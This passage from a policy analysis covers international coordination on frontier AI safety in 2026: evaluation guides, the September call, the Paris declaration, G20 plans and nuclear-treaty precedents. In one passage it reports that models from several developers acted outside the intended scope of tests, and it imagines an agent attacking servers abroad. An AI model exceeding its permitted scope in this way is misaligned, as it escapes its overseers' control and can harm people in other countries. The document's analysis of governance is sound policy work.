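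They completed their first joint guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it is for outside evaluators and covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings and scoring, ways to draw out a model's best performance, and record-keeping. Three members also published their own answers to some of the open questions:

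- Canada's institute recommended openness about the purpose and method of a test, but not about dangerous datasets or ways around safeguards. This is close to the three-tier proposal of 2025.
- France's recommended deciding first which decision a test will inform, then running a light test to see whether a fuller one is worthwhile.
- Singapore's discussed how to test a whole AI product instead of the model alone.

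The Network's first guide came 26 months after the Seoul plan, but ten members and anyone else can now use the same text. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. Nothing public suggests that it also passes on urgent warnings or arranges access to unreleased models.

### Who signed the September call

The wider push of September 2026 came from political leaders, not testers. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly's week of speeches opened, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three requests:

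- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

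*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (AFP, The Jakarta Post, 2026) described these as binding safety measures. The call itself is not binding, and its most ambitious request is only to explore an institution.

Accounts of the number of signatories differ. The official announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list of names matches this if Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed, is counted once and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, is left out. AFP reported more than 20 countries. A day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, which is the total if Finland is counted twice. In October, Uuk relayed a Politico report that 20 other countries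 had joined Finland and Norway, making 22. The call remained open for signature, so later endorsements may explain the higher figures, but the launch list includes only 20 countries.

The absences matter more than the exact total because the governments with legal authority over most frontier developers stayed out. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea is not on the launch list either, so the list includes only half of the International Network's members.

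President Trump told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He has also dismissed warnings of existential risk from AI as a hoax, Uuk reports. Andy Burnham spoke a few hours after Trump and offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards. He argued that Britain was well placed for this because it was close to the United States and the EU and worked with China, India and Brazil.

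Burnham did not publicly link this offer to Britain's absence from the call, but the two are consistent, because a government that hopes to bring Washington into an agreement has reason not to sign a text that Washington is bound to reject.

Seven weeks later Britain did sign a multilateral text, in Paris. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) are the same document under two names. The leaders of nine countries signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It does not propose a new international institution, which may have made it easier for Britain to sign.

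The signatories in Paris agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public repository. They also want rapid alert systems and a shared way to classify incidents. They promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for governments to share incident reports "would help".

| Government | International Network | September call, launch list | Paris declaration |
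|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | No |
| Australia, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom, France, Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States, South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| China, India | No | No | No |

Nine companies also signed in Paris, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to keep mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Their promise on outside evaluation is weaker, because it applies only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is weak. That criticism is fair, since a company could honour the evaluation promise without changing its practices. But the signatures show that American developers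 will sometimes join an international text when their government does not.

### The G7 and Britain's G20 plan

The G7 brings together the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the EU also takes part. In 2023 its members agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through a process they called the Hiroshima process. The Paris signatories want to build on that process and on an AI meeting at the G7 in Evian, among other work. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said in autumn 2026 that talks on AI security were under way in forums such as the G7.

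The G7 is a promising size for this work. Its seven governments and the EU are few enough to negotiate together, and they include the home countries of nearly all leading developers outside China. By November, all of the seven except Italy and the United States had signed either the September call or the Paris declaration. But the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have the most influence over its agenda, so a European plan for binding rules is unlikely to get far there.

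Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, is using that group instead. The G20 includes China and India, so an agreement there would cover governments that have joined neither the Network nor the autumn's two declarations. Burnham wants leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact", named after the summit's host city. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Its core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

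That principle may be the easiest part to agree on, since Xi Jinping has endorsed it and Trump has reportedly accepted a version of it for military decisions. Independent checks will be harder because American and Chinese developers would both have to let outsiders examine their work, perhaps with foreigners reading the results.

The G20 reaches decisions by consensus, so any member can block a text or weaken it until it requires very little. Eight of its 19 member countries had signed one of the two autumn declarations by November, and the European Commission had signed the first. The other eleven include the United States, China, India, Russia and Brazil. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and very tight deadlines among the plan's difficulties. The British government was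 also struggling internally in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. If the talks drag on, UK AISI could wait longer for a legal right to see unreleased models. The government could reasonably reply that companies would resent a British law that a global agreement contradicted a year later. But a domestic law on access would also give Britain a concrete example to offer other countries.

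### Speed and the cost of adding members

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum and tested two unreleased models within about 13 months of announcing their institutes. The Network took more than two years to produce a guide, partly because ten delegations have more objections to reconcile than two.

Larger groups can also move fast when an event has frightened them. Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, and the Paris signatories met seven weeks after the September call. A group can agree quickly on a principle or a simple duty to notify, but it is slower when members have to change how they work. The speed of a declaration is therefore a poor guide to how soon anyone will run a test or answer the phone.

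Bilateral agreements become hard to manage once many governments want to cooperate. Linking every pair in a group of *n* members takes *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 agreements, so the Network's ten members would need 45. Officials have to negotiate each agreement, keep its contact lists up to date and renew it. A centre as small as CAISI could hardly maintain nine such relationships properly.

Secrets, however, are harder to keep in larger groups, because each additional recipient might leak them. If, for illustration, each recipient has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak among *k* recipients is 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

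| Members, including the sender | Pair agreements needed | Illustrative chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 45 | 17% |
| 20 | 190 | 32% |

Sharing with nine partners instead of one raises the risk of a leak by about 15 percentage points. This is worthwhile only if the eight extra partners could prevent more than about 15 per cent of the harm a leak would do. A general description of a test is clearly worth sharing more widely, because a leak would do almost no damage. Wider sharing is probably not justified for a working method of attacking power stations, unless the sender can first turn it into advice on repairs.

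In practice, members' risks of leaking are neither equal nor independent. If one of the nine had a 10 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the total risk would rise to 23 per cent, so a careless member adds more risk than another careful one would. Having partners read the material at one secure site would lower the total risk.

Governments can also avoid most of the 45 agreements by letting one country act as a hub. Nine agreements with the United States would connect all ten members, and it is the natural choice because of its developers. But Japan would then depend on American officials to pass a warning on to Kenya, and under originator control those officials might need Japan's permission to do so. A shared agreement with a neutral secretariat would require only one text, and no single government could cut the others off from one another.

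### Who gets left out and who can walk away

Most countries have no bilateral AI safety arrangement, but AI incidents have not been confined to countries that have one. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had all acted outside the intended scope of tests by September 2026. An AI agent looking for a weak server could target one in any country, whether or not its government has signed a memorandum. A hospital in Sierra Leone could be a victim, and the country's government would have had no special channel for learning about the problem.

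Wider membership also makes rules more legitimate. If two rich countries agree how dangerous a model can be and still be released, people elsewhere will live with the consequences without having had a say. The signatories of the September call, which included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, responded to this by asking for access to testing expertise in every region. Support from such countries makes it harder to dismiss safety standards as a way for advanced economies to protect their own companies.

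Legitimacy in this sense doesn't give governments access to models. Kenya's support can make a standard fairer, but it cannot get an American laboratory to hand over an unreleased model. The US–UK pair has had that access but represents only two countries.

Durability is harder to compare. Among the bilateral arrangements, the Technology Prosperity Deal has stalled and the Trade and Technology Council has lapsed. The International Network has continued beyond the administration that launched it and kept all ten members, but its focus has narrowed and the United States appears not to have taken part in two exercises.

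*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) offers a sharper comparison from arms control. Under the bilateral New START treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. When Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, no third party could continue them. By contrast, when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the other governments stayed and international inspectors kept working. Iran complied at first but cut back as American sanctions intensified. The remaining governments couldn't replace the sanctions relief that the United States had withdrawn.

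The same would probably happen to the International Network if the United States left. The remaining nine members could keep writing guides and testing public models, but they would lose CAISI's expertise and probably some goodwill from American companies, which they need for more ambitious work.

Larger groups can exclude members too. In late 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20 summit in Miami, although South Africa is a full member and had just held the presidency. A seat in a multilateral group is therefore safer than a bilateral promise only if the host or the strongest member respects the group's rules.

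### Where to begin

People who want to start with bilateral arrangements point out that access and trust are concentrated in a few places. The most capable closed models come from American companies, and the officials who can handle the most dangerous findings mostly work for governments that already exchange intelligence. An agreement signed by many countries but not the United States would not get testers into those companies' laboratories. The German Marshall Fund applies similar reasoning to rivals, arguing that US–China talks, despite their poor record, could build the channels that more serious coordination will need. Supporters of the bilateral approach value a small working arrangement more than a large declaration, and say others can join once the arrangement has been shown to work.

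The best evidence against relying on bilateral arrangements alone is that models were withheld from UK AISI in 2026. Even the oldest partnership did not protect Britain's access, and Britain had no group of governments to join it in demanding an explanation.

Supporters of starting with wide membership think that having more governments involved could change this balance. If ten governments agreed that a developer must give evaluators access before selling in any of their markets, an American company would have a commercial reason to resist an informal request to exclude those evaluators. Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice even though Washington dislikes European regulation, which offers some support for this idea. Wide membership would also bring warnings to countries that no powerful government regards as a priority.

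But market power works only if members are willing to go without the product, and an export ban could still stop a company from complying. A large membership can also give many governments a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report the accusation that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. AI changes faster than most of the technologies on those lists, so an AI body that needed every member's consent to revise a test might always be a generation of models behind.

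A layered design tries to use each size of group for what it does well. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of institutes in five phases. Institutes would first run evaluations and develop their network, then use the AI summits to agree on safeguards, and later monitor compliance and trial data centre inspections. Countries would have a strong reason to join, because under a linked agreement only those with approved rules could import the most advanced chips.

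Two years later, the first phase has happened, and the second has produced a network that is smaller than Belfield imagined and writes guidance on measurement. The next step looks much less likely while Washington opposes international regulation. The proposal also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous, visible concentrations of chips. If developers found ways to spread training across many sites or to use far less computing power, import controls would be a weaker incentive and inspectors would have more trouble finding the training.

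Governments could build a more modest layered system without a new agency.

| Layer | Work it suits | What it should owe the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted pair | Unreleased models, full transcripts, working attacks | A warning without the dangerous details, by an agreed deadline |
| A small group such as Five Eyes | Urgent threat reports and defensive advice | A version that people without security clearance can use |
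| The International Network | Test methods, shared tasks, languages | Published guides and help for countries without an institute |
| The G20 or the UN | Contact points, a definition of an incident, a minimum duty to warn | Public reports on whether governments answered |

Existing arrangements mostly lack what the right-hand column describes. Without it, each group of governments in a layered system shares information only among its own members. A pair could promise, for instance, that whenever it learns of a danger to other countries' infrastructure, it will send them a short warning within 24 hours or tell a neutral official why it has not. The two governments could still keep secrets, but they would no longer stay silent merely because nobody was responsible for warning others.

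Some governments have recently pursued bilateral and multilateral coordination at the same time. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), issued in April, mentions the two countries' work together in larger forums, and both later signed the September call and the Paris declaration. Britain and Norway also signed the Paris declaration, and three days later they published the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers international governance as well as computing, defence and AI security. These cases don't show that the bilateral arrangements caused the wider agreements, since governments that like cooperating will tend to sign both.

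### What happened when nuclear and weapons talks began small

Past treaties are better cases for judging whether small agreements help or hinder large ones. Talks on banning nuclear tests had dragged on since 1958, for a time in a committee of 18 countries. In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow and settled a partial ban in less than two weeks. They opened it to all countries, and more than 100 had signed by the end of the year. But the three governments could not bring in the two they most needed, France and China, which refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere.

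The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar path. The United States and the Soviet Union made it possible by agreeing to present identical drafts to the committee in Geneva in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons found the treaty acceptable only after they won stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks. Nearly every country eventually joined. Wasil and colleagues find that international agencies often attract members in the same way, by sharing the benefits of a technology. For AI, that could mean helping countries without an AI safety institute test models.

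In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons stockpiles and try out inspections, which gave negotiators of a worldwide ban practical experience to draw on. The ban opened for signature in January 1993, with an inspection system far more detailed than anything in earlier treaties. A later bilateral agreement on destroying the weapons never entered into force, so even an incomplete partnership can teach negotiators something. The joint AI tests that Britain and the United States ran in 2024 could provide similar experience, because the two countries published enough detail for other institutes to learn from their mistakes.

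When two powers agree on terms first, they can make a wider treaty quicker to reach but easier to break, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had proposed a text under which the UN Secretary-General could investigate alleged biological attacks. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that sent complaints to the Security Council instead, where either could veto an investigation. The convention opened for signature the next year with no provision for inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

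A bilateral deal can also weaken an existing multilateral agreement. The United States agreed in 2005 to cooperate with India on civil nuclear energy, although India had built nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty. Three years later, the United States persuaded the group of countries that controls nuclear exports to make an exception for India. Supporters pointed out that India put more of its civilian reactors under international inspection. Critics thought the deal rewarded a country for staying out of the treaty, and Pakistan soon wanted the same treatment. An AI equivalent would be a bilateral promise to exempt one ally's companies from a test that everyone else had accepted.

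None of these treaties closely resembles an AI agreement. Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium, but the results of testing an AI model depend partly on who tests it and how. Private companies also did not own the nuclear arsenals. Still, the cases suggest that what two governments do with their agreement afterwards matters more than whether they begin alone. They helped when they opened it to other governments and accepted changes, and did harm when they removed checks on themselves or exempted a friendly country.

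Nuclear accident warnings may be the most useful precedent, because they require governments to give up little. Under the 1986 convention, a country notifies the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk, and the agency passes the information on to others. Each government therefore needs one reliable link to the agency in addition to any links with its neighbours. The convention also allows members to make bilateral arrangements, and Finland soon signed one with the Soviet Union.

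The United States and China could do something similar with their AI incident channel. If they agreed on a short warning form and a definition of an incident, they could publish both for other governments to adopt. Neither country has announced such a plan, but the proposed Manchester Compact already includes incident reporting, and the form and definition could serve as the first draft that British officials will need.
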